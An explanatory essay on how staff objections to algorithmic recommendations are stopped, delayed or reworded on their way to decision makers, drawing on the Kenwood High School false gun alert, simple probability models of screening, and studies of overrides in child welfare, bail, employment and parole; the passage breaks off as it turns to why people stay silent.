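# How human objections to AI recommendations are filtered before they reach decision makers

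## The path from an objection to a decision maker

Many organizations now use software that recommends decisions, such as which patient to see first, which payment to hold, or whether a camera image shows a weapon. The people who work with the software sometimes think it is wrong. An objection is a disagreement with the software's output that someone inside the organization voices or records. The objector often cannot change anything alone and needs a decision maker, the person or body with authority to change the outcome, the tool or the policy for using it. The intermediaries between them may be people (a supervisor, a support desk), procedures (an approval rule) or documents (a monthly report), and an objection can get lost or altered at any of them.

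A false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025 is an unusually well-documented example. The school district uses Omnilert, a system that searches security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. That evening the software flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of Doritos while he waited with three friends for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert also employs people to check such images, and as The Baltimore Banner reported that week, its monitoring team looked at this one, thought it showed a gun and passed it on. The district published the rest of the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

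- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the images and cancel the alert.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours are over, the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

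The four students sued in November 2026. By their account, which Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, retells, at least six cruisers pulled up and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. The officers had not seen the cancellation. (The students put the cruisers at the school by 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), slightly earlier than the district does.)

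The alarm reached armed police, but the human correction did not, although it existed eleven minutes before the principal's call. The district's procedure explains part of this. Its safety department was supposed to validate or cancel each alert, and only a validated alert was supposed to lead to a police call. Principals received copies of alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". But a principal with a worrying picture on a phone could still ring a police officer, and the cancellation did nothing to prevent that. A police department representative had taken part in the cancellation, agreeing at 7:06 that there was no threat, yet the department's officers were at the school seventeen minutes later.

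Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated and reported findings in November 2025 that The Baltimore Banner quoted at length. The office found no bias in the software and concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not just the bag, had set off the alert. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, and the investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation text. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the grounds. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the investigators also found weaknesses in school procedures that let cancelled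 alerts reach the police as possible live threats.

The district's changes were mostly about training. Within eight days of the incident, it had told administrators to take any concern straight to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools, and the police department had agreed to remind school officers of their after-hours procedures. In November, the district retrained all administrators and its police partners. It also said it would adopt the Inspector General's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and hold training twice a year.

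Retraining makes it more likely that the next principal will check before calling, but the correction would still depend on one person noticing a message. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, on its page *Omnilert*, proposes instead that every cancellation be logged automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before they send anyone. The committee represents the students, so it is not neutral, but its proposal would let the police see the correction however the alarm reached them.

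### The stages of the path

The Kenwood reviewers had more authority than most objectors. They could cancel the alert themselves, and their trouble began afterwards, when the cancellation had to catch up with an older message. A nurse or caseworker who disagrees with a tool usually has to persuade somebody else first. The objection may then have to get through most of these stages:

1. Forming it. Someone has to notice that the output looks wrong and be willing to say so. A doubt that stays private is not yet an objection.
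2. Recording it. A remark to a colleague lasts as long as the conversation. The students allege that officers at Kenwood, having found no gun, said "AI is not the best" and muttered about "stupid AI cameras". If so, they were objecting to the tool in front of four teenagers who had no say over it.
3. Getting it past rules and supervisors. An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The rules may allow one freely, demand a written reason, or require an approval chain, a sequence of people who must each agree before the override takes effect.
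4. Surviving summary. Few senior people read individual tickets. They read a chart or a paragraph that someone else has made out of the tickets.
5. Being heard in a meeting, where the objection competes for time with everything else on the agenda and where the group may already lean towards the tool.
6. Going around the chain, if the ordinary route has failed. A dissent channel is a formal route that carries an objection around the objector's own managers.

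Losses at successive stages multiply. Call the share of objections that enter a stage and leave it still recognizable as objections that stage's pass-through rate. Suppose that recording, approval, summary and the meeting each have a pass-through rate of 80 percent, which would look respectable to anyone inspecting a single stage. Then $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, and about 41 of every 100 objections arrive. Making one of the four stages perfect raises the total only to 51. And if one stage lets through 10 percent, no improvement to the others can bring the total above 10 percent. (These are invented numbers, and a low rate is not always bad, since some objections are mistaken.)

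Nobody seems to have measured such rates along a whole path for modern AI, and the evidence on the separate stages comes from different kinds of system. Kenwood involved an image-recognition system of the 2020s, but it is one incident, and some of its details come from a lawsuit that no court has decided. Much of what researchers know about overrides, support desks and hierarchies comes from older business software, fixed-rule algorithms, and inquiries into accidents that did not involve AI. The older evidence probably applies better to human obstacles, such as a supervisor who dislikes bad news, than to obstacles that depend on the tool, such as a user being unable to see why it produced its answer.

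### One wrong output or a wrong tool

The reviewers who cancelled the Kenwood alert made a case-level objection, meaning that they thought one particular output was wrong. A system-level objection is that the tool, or the way the organization uses it, is wrong across many cases. The two need different decision makers. An objection to a single alert needs to reach someone on duty who can see the picture and has the authority to cancel, and that person has to decide within minutes. A complaint that the software raises too many false alarms needs to reach someone who can change its settings, the procedures around it or the contract, which in Baltimore County runs for three years and costs $2.6 million. That person needs evidence from many cases and can take weeks to decide.

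An override settles one case but leaves the tool unchanged. Cancelling the Kenwood alert did not change how the software treats a hand held at an angle near the hip. The next month, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same district, where they searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025). A reviewer cannot tell from one image whether the two errors had anything in common. Somebody has to collect the cancellations, look for a pattern and take it to the people who run the contract. If nobody has that job, reviewers can correct the same fault every week without the organization learning of it.

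Sometimes an objection about the whole system also goes to someone who has authority only over individual cases. For example, a caseworker complains that a scoring tool underrates applicants from rural areas, and the supervisor responds by correcting one applicant's score. The supervisor has helped and can fairly close the ticket, but the complaint has not reached anyone who can change the tool.

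In Baltimore County, the broader objections went mainly through people outside the school system's line of command. A county councilman publicly called for a review of the district's procedures. The Inspector General opened the investigation after receiving several complaints, including that the district was running an "ineffective and inefficient" AI. The students are now asking a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

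### Four ways of failing to arrive

An objection can be stopped, delayed, reworded or counted away, and the remedies differ.

A stopped objection reaches an intermediary but goes no further. The cancellation, for example, went to people on Omnilert's notification list, but none of them relayed it to the officers who drove to Kenwood.

The same cancellation was available to the principal, who read it only after the police had finished. Delay does the most harm when people act quickly on the machine's output. In the best-known American case, which involved no AI, state officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to recall a false missile alert sent to thousands of residents (Civil Beat, *Hawaii false missile alert new problems found in federal warning system*, 2018). An objection to a slower decision, such as whether to renew a software contract, can be delayed a month and still arrive in time.

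Rewording an objection is harder to detect than dropping it, because the decision maker still receives a message. If "the tool is wrong about these patients" becomes "staff would like more training on the tool", the decision maker approves a training budget. The complaints in Baltimore County were partly about whether the technology worked, but the resulting recommendations were largely for retraining and changes to notifications. This doesn't prove that the complaints were distorted, since the Inspector General did examine the software and may well have been right that the procedures were the larger problem. But anyone who saw only the recommendations would have trouble guessing that some of the complaints had been about the AI itself.

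When an objection is reported only as part of a total, readers cannot tell what the objector meant. The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. The students cite the investigation as evidence that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Both readings are possible because "did not require police notification" covers both a reviewer who thought "this is a bag of chips, and the software got it badly wrong" and one who thought "this was worth checking, and it turned out to be a toy". The first reviewer objected to the software's output, but the total does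 not distinguish that objection from a routine check.

Objections can be filtered out without bad intent. Some filtering is deliberate, and the psychologist Irving Janis called group members who shield a leader from unwelcome information "mindguards." But nothing in the published accounts of Kenwood suggests that anyone wanted to suppress the cancellation. An enlarged picture on a small screen was probably enough to keep it from getting through.

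### Gatekeepers and uncertainty absorption

The idea of a gatekeeper comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied in the early 1940s why American families ate what they did. Food reached the table through channels, such as the grocery store or the family garden, and Lewin called the points where somebody decided whether an item went further "gates". Anyone who wanted to change a family's diet had to influence the gatekeeper, usually the housewife, more than the people at the table. Lewin also noticed that the same force can work in opposite directions on the two sides of a gate. A high price discourages a shopper from buying a good cut of meat, but once the meat is in the kitchen, the price becomes a reason not to waste it. Lewin later suggested that news moves through channels in a similar way, and objections plausibly do too. A form that takes an hour to fill in will put off most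 objectors, and the few who complete it may press their case harder because of the time it took. People can also become gatekeepers without anyone appointing them, as did the Kenwood principal, whom the district had put on the notification list only to keep informed.

Lewin's gate mostly explains whether information passes. *Organizations* (1958), by James March and Herbert Simon, describes what happens to its content on the way. The book uses the term uncertainty absorption for drawing a conclusion from evidence and then passing on the conclusion without the evidence or the doubts behind it. Large organizations could not function without this, because nobody at the top has time to examine everything that people lower down have seen. But the recipient has little means of checking the conclusion and must largely trust whoever drew it. The students at Kenwood allege that the software put the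 probability of a firearm at 90 percent. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gave no probability. Objections lose their detail in the same way. Suppose a radiographer writes that a tool seems to misread images from the older of two scanners, that this has happened four times since March, and that the scanner might be the cause. The support desk logs "user reports accuracy issue". A manager reading that entry cannot tell whether it refers to four documented errors or one user's passing frustration, and has no reason to ask about the scanner.

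## When screening objections helps and when it hides errors

If a manager sees only entries like "user reports accuracy issue" and has time to take up half of them, the half sent forward will be more or less random. A manager who knew about the older scanner could pick out the entries that deserve a senior person's time. Both managers shorten the list, but they leave the decision maker with very different information. An invented example shows the difference in numbers.

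### What a decision maker can infer from silence

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 sound and 100 flawed. Staff object to 60 of the flawed ones (valid objections) and 45 of the sound ones (mistaken objections), so 57 percent of the 105 objections are valid.

The decision maker learns from both objections and their absence. If every objection gets through, 895 recommendations arrive unchallenged, and 40 of those are flawed. An unchallenged recommendation therefore has a 4.5 percent chance of being flawed, down from 10 percent before staff reviewed any.

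If three managers stand in between, and each passes on 70 percent of the objections they receive, valid or not, only $0.7^3 \approx 34$ percent of objections arrive, about 21 valid ones and 15 mistaken ones. The decision maker then sees 964 unchallenged recommendations, of which 79 (8.2 percent) are flawed. Silence is now nearly worthless as evidence, but the decision maker sees nothing that would reveal this. A decision maker who assumes that staff would have spoken up will still believe that only 4.5 percent of the unchallenged recommendations are flawed.

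Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{no objection arrives}) = \frac{p(1-dv)}{p(1-dv) + (1-p)(1-em)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of recommendations that are flawed (0.1), $d$ is the share of flawed ones that staff object to (0.6), and $e$ is the share of sound ones that they object to (0.05). The filter passes a share $v$ of valid objections and a share $m$ of mistaken ones. With no filter, $v = m = 1$ and the formula gives $0.04/0.895$. With the three managers, $v = m = 0.343$ and it gives $0.079/0.964$.

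Suppose one informed screener replaces the three managers and passes on 90 percent of valid objections and 20 percent of mistaken ones. The decision maker then receives 63 objections instead of 105, a 40 percent reduction. Of these, 54 are valid and 9 are mistaken. Of the 937 recommendations that arrive without an objection, 46 (4.9 percent) are flawed, so the decision maker can draw almost the same conclusion from the absence of an objection as before.

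The informed screener does better than the three managers because it can tell valid objections from mistaken ones, not only because it is less strict. If somebody cut the list to 63 by discarding objections at random, 36 valid and 27 mistaken objections would arrive, and 6.8 percent of the unchallenged recommendations would be flawed. The load would be the same as with the informed screener, so the whole difference between these two cases comes from the screener's ability to tell objections apart. The ratio $v/m$ is a convenient measure of this ability, and it is 4.5 for the informed screener. Screening multiplies the odds that an arriving objection is valid by this ratio, here from 60:45 to 54:9. A random filter has a ratio of 1, so those odds stay the same however many objections it removes.

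Whether screening is worthwhile depends on what it saves and what it loses. The informed screener spares the decision maker 42 objections and loses 6 valid ones, so the arrangement pays if losing a valid objection costs less than seven times as much as hearing one. For the three managers the figures are 69 spared and 39 lost, and the break-even point is 1.75. In fact it is 1.75 for any random filter, strict or lax, because such a filter discards valid and mistaken objections in the proportions in which they come. If a hearing takes ten minutes, random filtering makes sense only where a missed flaw matters less than about eighteen minutes of the decision maker's time. (This is generous to the three managers, who between them read about 230 objections in order to spare the top 69.)

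The case for screening is stronger than these break-even figures suggest, because senior people have limited time. If the decision maker can properly review only 63 objections, sending every objection to the top means that only the first 63, or the 63 easiest to reach, get reviewed. That is close to a random filter, and it leaves the figure for silence at 6.8 percent. Some selection is unavoidable, and an informed screener will usually choose better than the order of an inbox.

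Filtering also does no harm when the objections carry no information. If staff objected to flawed and sound recommendations at the same rate, an unchallenged recommendation would have a 10 percent chance of being flawed with or without a filter. The harm done by a bad filter therefore depends on how well staff can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones.

### More layers or more routes

Suppose a staff member can send the same objection up two chains, each with three managers who each pass on a random 70 percent of objections. The objection fails to arrive only if both chains stop it, so if the chains are independent, its chance of arrival is $1 - (1 - 0.343)^2 \approx 57$ percent, up from 34 percent with one chain. If the managers in both chains dislike the same kind of complaint, then when one chain stops an objection, the other probably will too, and the gain shrinks towards zero.

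Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analyzed the general problem for organizations that choose among projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the way an organization arranges its judges affects how these errors combine. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several units decide separately, and one may accept a project that another has rejected. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the analysis to committees, which need a set number of votes to approve a project, and to the cost of evaluating projects.

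An objection can take the place of the project, with "pass it on" in the place of "approve". Applied to the example, this gives:

| Arrangement | Valid objections arriving | Mistaken objections arriving | Total | Unchallenged recommendations that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 45 | 105 | 4.5% |
| Three managers in a row, passing 70% at random | 21 | 15 | 36 | 8.2% |
| Two such chains side by side | 34 | 26 | 60 | 7.0% |
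| One informed screener | 54 | 9 | 63 | 4.9% |
| Two informed screeners, both must pass it | 49 | 2 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Two informed screeners, either may pass it | 59 | 16 | 76 | 4.4% |
| Three informed screeners, majority decides | 58 | 5 | 63 | 4.4% |

(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Requiring a second informed screener to agree before an objection passes removes about seven more mistaken objections but also about five more valid ones, which is a poor trade if missed flaws are at all serious. Letting either screener pass an objection keeps 59 of the 60 valid ones and still cuts the load by more than a quarter. The majority rule looks best here because the load is the same as with a single screener and almost no valid objections are lost, but three people have to read every objection.

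These figures come from a model in which screeners err independently, have no stake in the answer, and each return a yes or a no without altering the objection. People who share an office, a manager, and beliefs about the tool will often make the same mistakes, and then the second and third opinions add much less.

Two older works examine how messages change as they pass through many layers of an organization. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), assumed that officials want promotion and choose what to pass upwards partly with that in mind. Oliver Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), assumed that each layer of a firm fulfills only a fraction of what the layer above intends. These fractions multiply and eventually limit how large the firm can profitably grow. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the three managers, except that intentions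 pass down instead of objections passing up. Williamson treats the loss as the same at every layer and for every message. Tullock's assumption is less tidy but probably more realistic for objections, since an official who hopes for promotion has more reason to hold back a complaint about a superior's new tool than a report of a broken printer.

Economists have since modeled intermediaries who choose their words to get the outcome they want. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel considered a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who must act on them, but whose preferred action differs somewhat from the sender's. In their simplest case, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the sender wants an action that is higher than the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount. The receiver knows this and would discount an exact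 figure as exaggerated, so the sender can credibly communicate only a range. The ranges become coarser as the gap between their aims grows, and once it reaches a quarter of the scale, the sender can communicate nothing. By this reasoning, a supervisor who favors the tool slightly more than the decision maker does could credibly report that a problem is "minor" or "serious", but not how serious.

Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada extended this to chains of intermediaries in *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013). As long as nobody deliberately randomizes, adding strategic intermediaries cannot improve the information that arrives, and their order makes no difference. With randomizing, an intermediary can sometimes help. These models assume that everyone understands everyone else's motives, and that talk is free and impossible to check. But an objection can be checked if it comes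 with evidence. If a supervisor calls the radiographer's complaint minor but the four misread images are attached, the decision maker can look at them instead of taking the supervisor's word for it.

### Staff who could see what the tool had missed

None of this shows how often real objectors are right. Researchers have mostly studied overrides, because remarks to a supervisor often go unrecorded. In the studies below, people could override the recommendation themselves, sometimes with a supervisor's consent. The tools produced risk scores and other statistical predictions, using methods from simple point systems to machine learning. None of them was a language model.

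The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, call workers at the county's child welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to estimate each child's risk of being reported again and of being placed in care outside the home, and it displays the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 18 or more for care outside the home flags the case as "mandatory", and the worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

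For a time, some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some families received scores that ignored part of their history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and found that workers' decisions fitted the correct scores, which the workers had never seen, better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 percent of the underscored cases, whose displayed score was too low, for investigation, against about 30 percent of the rest. Once a social worker had visited, the county opened a case for more than half of the underscored families investigated and for only 15 percent of the others.

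The workers had information the broken tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, where the missing history was still correct. They had also learned the job before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason to doubt it. The study found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed.

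The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalyzed the fault in a longer paper with the same main title and were more cautious. They compared cases while allowing for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker. They also found that the errors weren't random, because a family's characteristics partly predicted how wrong its score would be. This makes sense, since a query that wrongly returns zero earlier reports changes nothing for a family that has none. So the families whose scores were too low may have been riskier than others with the same score, and workers may have responded to that risk without noticing anything odd about the score. Still, the workers didn't follow the score blindly, and the county's later decisions to provide services suggest that many of the extra investigations were justified.

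The researchers had much less evidence on the opposite error, and it points the other way. The fault put a mandatory flag on a family that should not have had one in only 41 cases. Workers seemed to investigate these families more often than similar families without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The researchers could not be confident with so few cases, but they took the pattern as a hint that having to ask a supervisor had pushed workers into needless investigations. If that is right, workers' judgment helped least where the county filtered their overrides.

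### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points-based risk score there recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

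Some of these overrides need not reflect any disagreement about risk, because a judge may just prefer to release more people. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the defendants whom judge $j$ released. $M_{s(j)}$ is what that rate would have been if the court had released the same share of defendants in order of their risk scores. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm did.

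$M_{s(j)}$ includes people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the results across judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below that score had been released.

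On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made override decisions that were no better than random.

These judges had little information of their own. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The report contained some facts that the score left out, such as the details of the charges or a note that the defendant was homeless. Judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used such facts well. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk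 defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on pretrial release.

People can talk to the person they are deciding about and still do worse than an algorithm, as most caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service did. The agency uses a machine learning model with 26 inputs to predict who will find work unaided. The model recommends either independent job search or a program such as coaching or training, and the caseworker decides after a remote meeting with the jobseeker. The model was not very good; by the agency's count, it classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification.

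In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) applied the method from the bail study to 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Only 20 percent of the caseworkers did better than the algorithm at leaving the most employable people to search alone, though 71 percent did better than random assignment. If caseworkers had followed the algorithm at the same assignment rate, the share of people left to search alone who were in full-time work within six months would have been 1.3 percentage points higher.

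This may partly reflect a difference in aims. A caseworker is also supposed to consider who would gain most from a program, and that can be someone who would probably have found work anyway. Rambjer therefore also looked at employment among all jobseekers. Having a caseworker who departed from the recommendation at the average rate (13.5 percent of decisions), rather than one who never did, lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. At twelve months the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. So if caseworkers were trying to choose the people who would gain most, they don't appear to have succeeded within the first year.

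Other fields look similar on the whole. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that hiring managers who often override a recommendation make worse hires, and that most departures from a guideline for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

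The Allegheny County results are compatible with those on bail and employment because the studies tested different things. In Allegheny County the tool was broken, and a worker could find the missing facts by opening a file. In the bail and employment studies the tools worked as designed, and their errors came mostly from the difficulty of predicting what people will do. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will miss a court date next month. The Allegheny researchers also did not test whether the workers would have beaten a correctly calculated score. Someone who notices when a score doesn't fit the record could still be bad at improving on a score that does.

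### What counts as being right

The studies also differ in how they measure a good decision. In Allegheny County, the main measure was whether the county provided services or reopened a case after an investigation. Those outcomes are also decisions by the agency, and they are available only for families that workers chose to investigate. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Grimon and Mills (2025) that used injuries recorded by hospitals, a more independent measure. Injuries fell when child protection staff had a risk score to consult. But the trial compared decisions with and without a score, so it supports giving staff the score but does not show whether it helped when they departed from it.

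Sometimes a worker departs from a score without disagreeing with it. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a tool in a large western American county that predicts risk from a family's history but doesn't use the facts of the current report, which the law requires staff to consider. If a teacher reports fresh bruises on a child from a family with no record, the score may be low and correctly calculated, but investigating may still be the right decision. If researchers counted that decision as an override and checked it against the family's predicted risk, they would record it as a mistake.

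Fairness raises a similar problem. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. According to a co-author's summary for the research group GroupLens, the tool's decisions would have led to investigations of 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children between August 2016 and May 2018, while workers investigated 50 and 43 percent. The racial gap could be smaller under the workers partly because they investigated fewer families overall. However, Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and still found that the gap between cases involving Black children and all other cases was 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for the workers.

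Workers told Cheng's team that the tool scored people with a lot of recorded contact with public agencies too high, and they thought such contact was more common among Black families. Most said they were just reading the records in context, not trying to reduce disparities. One said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, since neither comparison establishes which children were in danger. In Sweden, the algorithm recommended programs to 16 percent of immigrants and 7 percent of natives, a larger difference than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, mostly by sending more natives to programs, but Rambjer found that their departures from its recommendations lowered employment among natives within six months and had no detectable effect on employment among immigrants. Whether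 the caseworkers improved on the algorithm depends on how much the agency values equal access.

The hardest result to interpret comes from Georgia, where parole officers can set closer or lighter supervision than a risk score recommends. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. Powell worked for the state department that supervises these people. New arrests within three years were 5 to 8 percentage points lower where officers had chosen closer supervision than recommended. Lighter supervision than recommended made no clear difference.

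Closer supervision may itself prevent arrests, so this result may not show that the officers picked the right people. Supervision might have worked equally well on parolees chosen at random. The groups also differed from the start. Parolees whom officers put under closer supervision had served longer sentences (2.5 years on average, against 1.7 for those whose officers followed the score) and had more arrests for violence. But they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for property and drug offenses, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again anyway. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose people they considered riskier and that the true benefit is therefore probably larger than it looks. That would follow if the officers were judging how likely a new arrest was, but they may have been thinking more about how serious a new offense would be.

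Another reason not to apply any of these rates to other workplaces is that people are more likely to override when doing so carries little risk for them, and a recommendation can change that risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, and suggests that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. Where overriding is risky, the overrides that remain in the data may be unusually well founded, or may just come from unusually confident people.

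### What a screener needs in order to discriminate

Even if nine out of ten judges override badly, the bail study suggests that it would be difficult to screen their overrides using the case file. The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on paper. Choosing experienced judges would not have helped either, because the two groups had similar years of service, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A supervisor who saw only the score, the file and the judge's decision would have had little basis for telling good overrides from bad ones, and might have acted much like one of the three managers in the example.

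Track records are of limited use for identifying whose overrides to trust. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of the 62 judges beat the algorithm, but even with about 600 cases per judge on average, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones did. A nurse or loan officer who overrides a tool twice a month will not build up a record that long in any reasonable time.

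The objector's reason may be more informative. Swedish caseworkers had to record one when they departed from a recommendation of job search assistance. Rambjer compared the later employment rate of people whom caseworkers left to search alone with the 55.6 percent expected under random assignment. Employment was 23.5 percentage points above that benchmark when the caseworker wrote that the person already had some work or would start a job soon, and 6.8 points above when the reason was a general judgment that the person had good prospects. It was 32 points below when the jobseeker had declined the program. A screener who wanted to predict employment could have used these reasons to sort strong overrides from weak ones without knowing anything about the caseworker.

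The reasons need some interpretation, though. Employment was also 17.5 points below the benchmark for people whom caseworkers excluded for sitting on a company's board, but those people were not eligible for the program. The caseworkers were applying a rule, so it would be wrong to count these overrides as bad predictions.

A reason that someone can check is better still. A supervisor can confirm "the record shows three earlier reports and the score doesn't seem to reflect them" in a few minutes, but "the score looks too low" includes nothing to check. The Allegheny workers could write the second kind of note but probably not the first, because their screen displayed the score without its inputs. They could disagree with the score but couldn't see that a query had returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but also that workers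 might have trusted the displayed figures and stopped checking the original records.

An organization can easily misjudge its screeners, even when they have good reasons to work from. The obvious test is the share of objections reaching the decision maker that turn out to be valid. In the example, the informed screener scores 86 percent and a random filter scores 57, so the test ranks them correctly. But a screener who passed on only the ten most obvious valid objections and stopped the other 95 would score 100 percent. The decision maker would be pleased with the quality of these objections, yet 9.1 percent of the unchallenged recommendations would be flawed, almost as many as if staff had never looked. The test cannot detect the 50 valid objections that this screener stopped, and the organization will find them only if someone checks a sample of the stopped objections.

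## Why people do not object in the first place

An organization that checks a sample of its stopped objections will still miss the ones nobody made. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, if staff kept a random half of their disagreements to themselves and every objection they raised reached the decision maker, 7.4 percent of the unchallenged recommendations would be flawed instead of 4.5 percent. A filter that discarded half of all objections at random would cause the same increase, but someone could check the objections it discarded.

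People often keep objections to themselves because of how they expect someone more senior to react, so nobody has to block the objection. The pattern is much older than AI. In a 1970 experiment, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked people to tell a fellow participant to phone home, and they were more willing to mention that good news was waiting than that bad news was. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85 percent of whom remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Many feared that others would think badly of them, and some expected that speaking up would achieve nothing. Because a single occasion was enough to count, the figure does not show what share of their concerns people withhold. Still, an objection to an AI tool is bad news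 for whoever chose the tool, and the objector may have to deliver it to that person.

### What it costs to disagree

Suppose a nurse thinks there is a probability $q$ that a tool's recommendation is wrong. If the nurse follows it and it is wrong, the nurse takes some blame, $F$, but shares the responsibility with the tool, the people who bought it and every colleague who would have done the same. If the nurse overrides it and it was right, the blame, $O$, falls on the nurse alone. Overriding also takes some effort and explanation, $E$, whether or not it turns out to be justified. Leaving aside the patient's welfare, which most nurses would put first, overriding is the cheaper choice only if

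$$qF > (1-q)O + E, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{O+E}{F+O}$$

If the nurse would be blamed equally for a wrong override and for following a wrong recommendation, and explaining an override takes no effort, the nurse should override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as following a wrong recommendation ($F=1$, $O=4$), the nurse needs to be 80 percent sure. Adding a modest burden of explaining ($E=0.5$) raises this to 90 percent. If that burden is greater than the blame for following a wrong recommendation, the threshold passes 100 percent, and the nurse is better off staying silent even when certain. The numbers are invented, but they show how a person acting sensibly can have serious doubts and never voice them.

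Telling a supervisor about a doubt is usually less risky than overriding an AI recommendation, because the supervisor then shares responsibility for the decision. Most of the studies below measure overrides or the use of AI advice, so they are indirect evidence about whether people voice objections.

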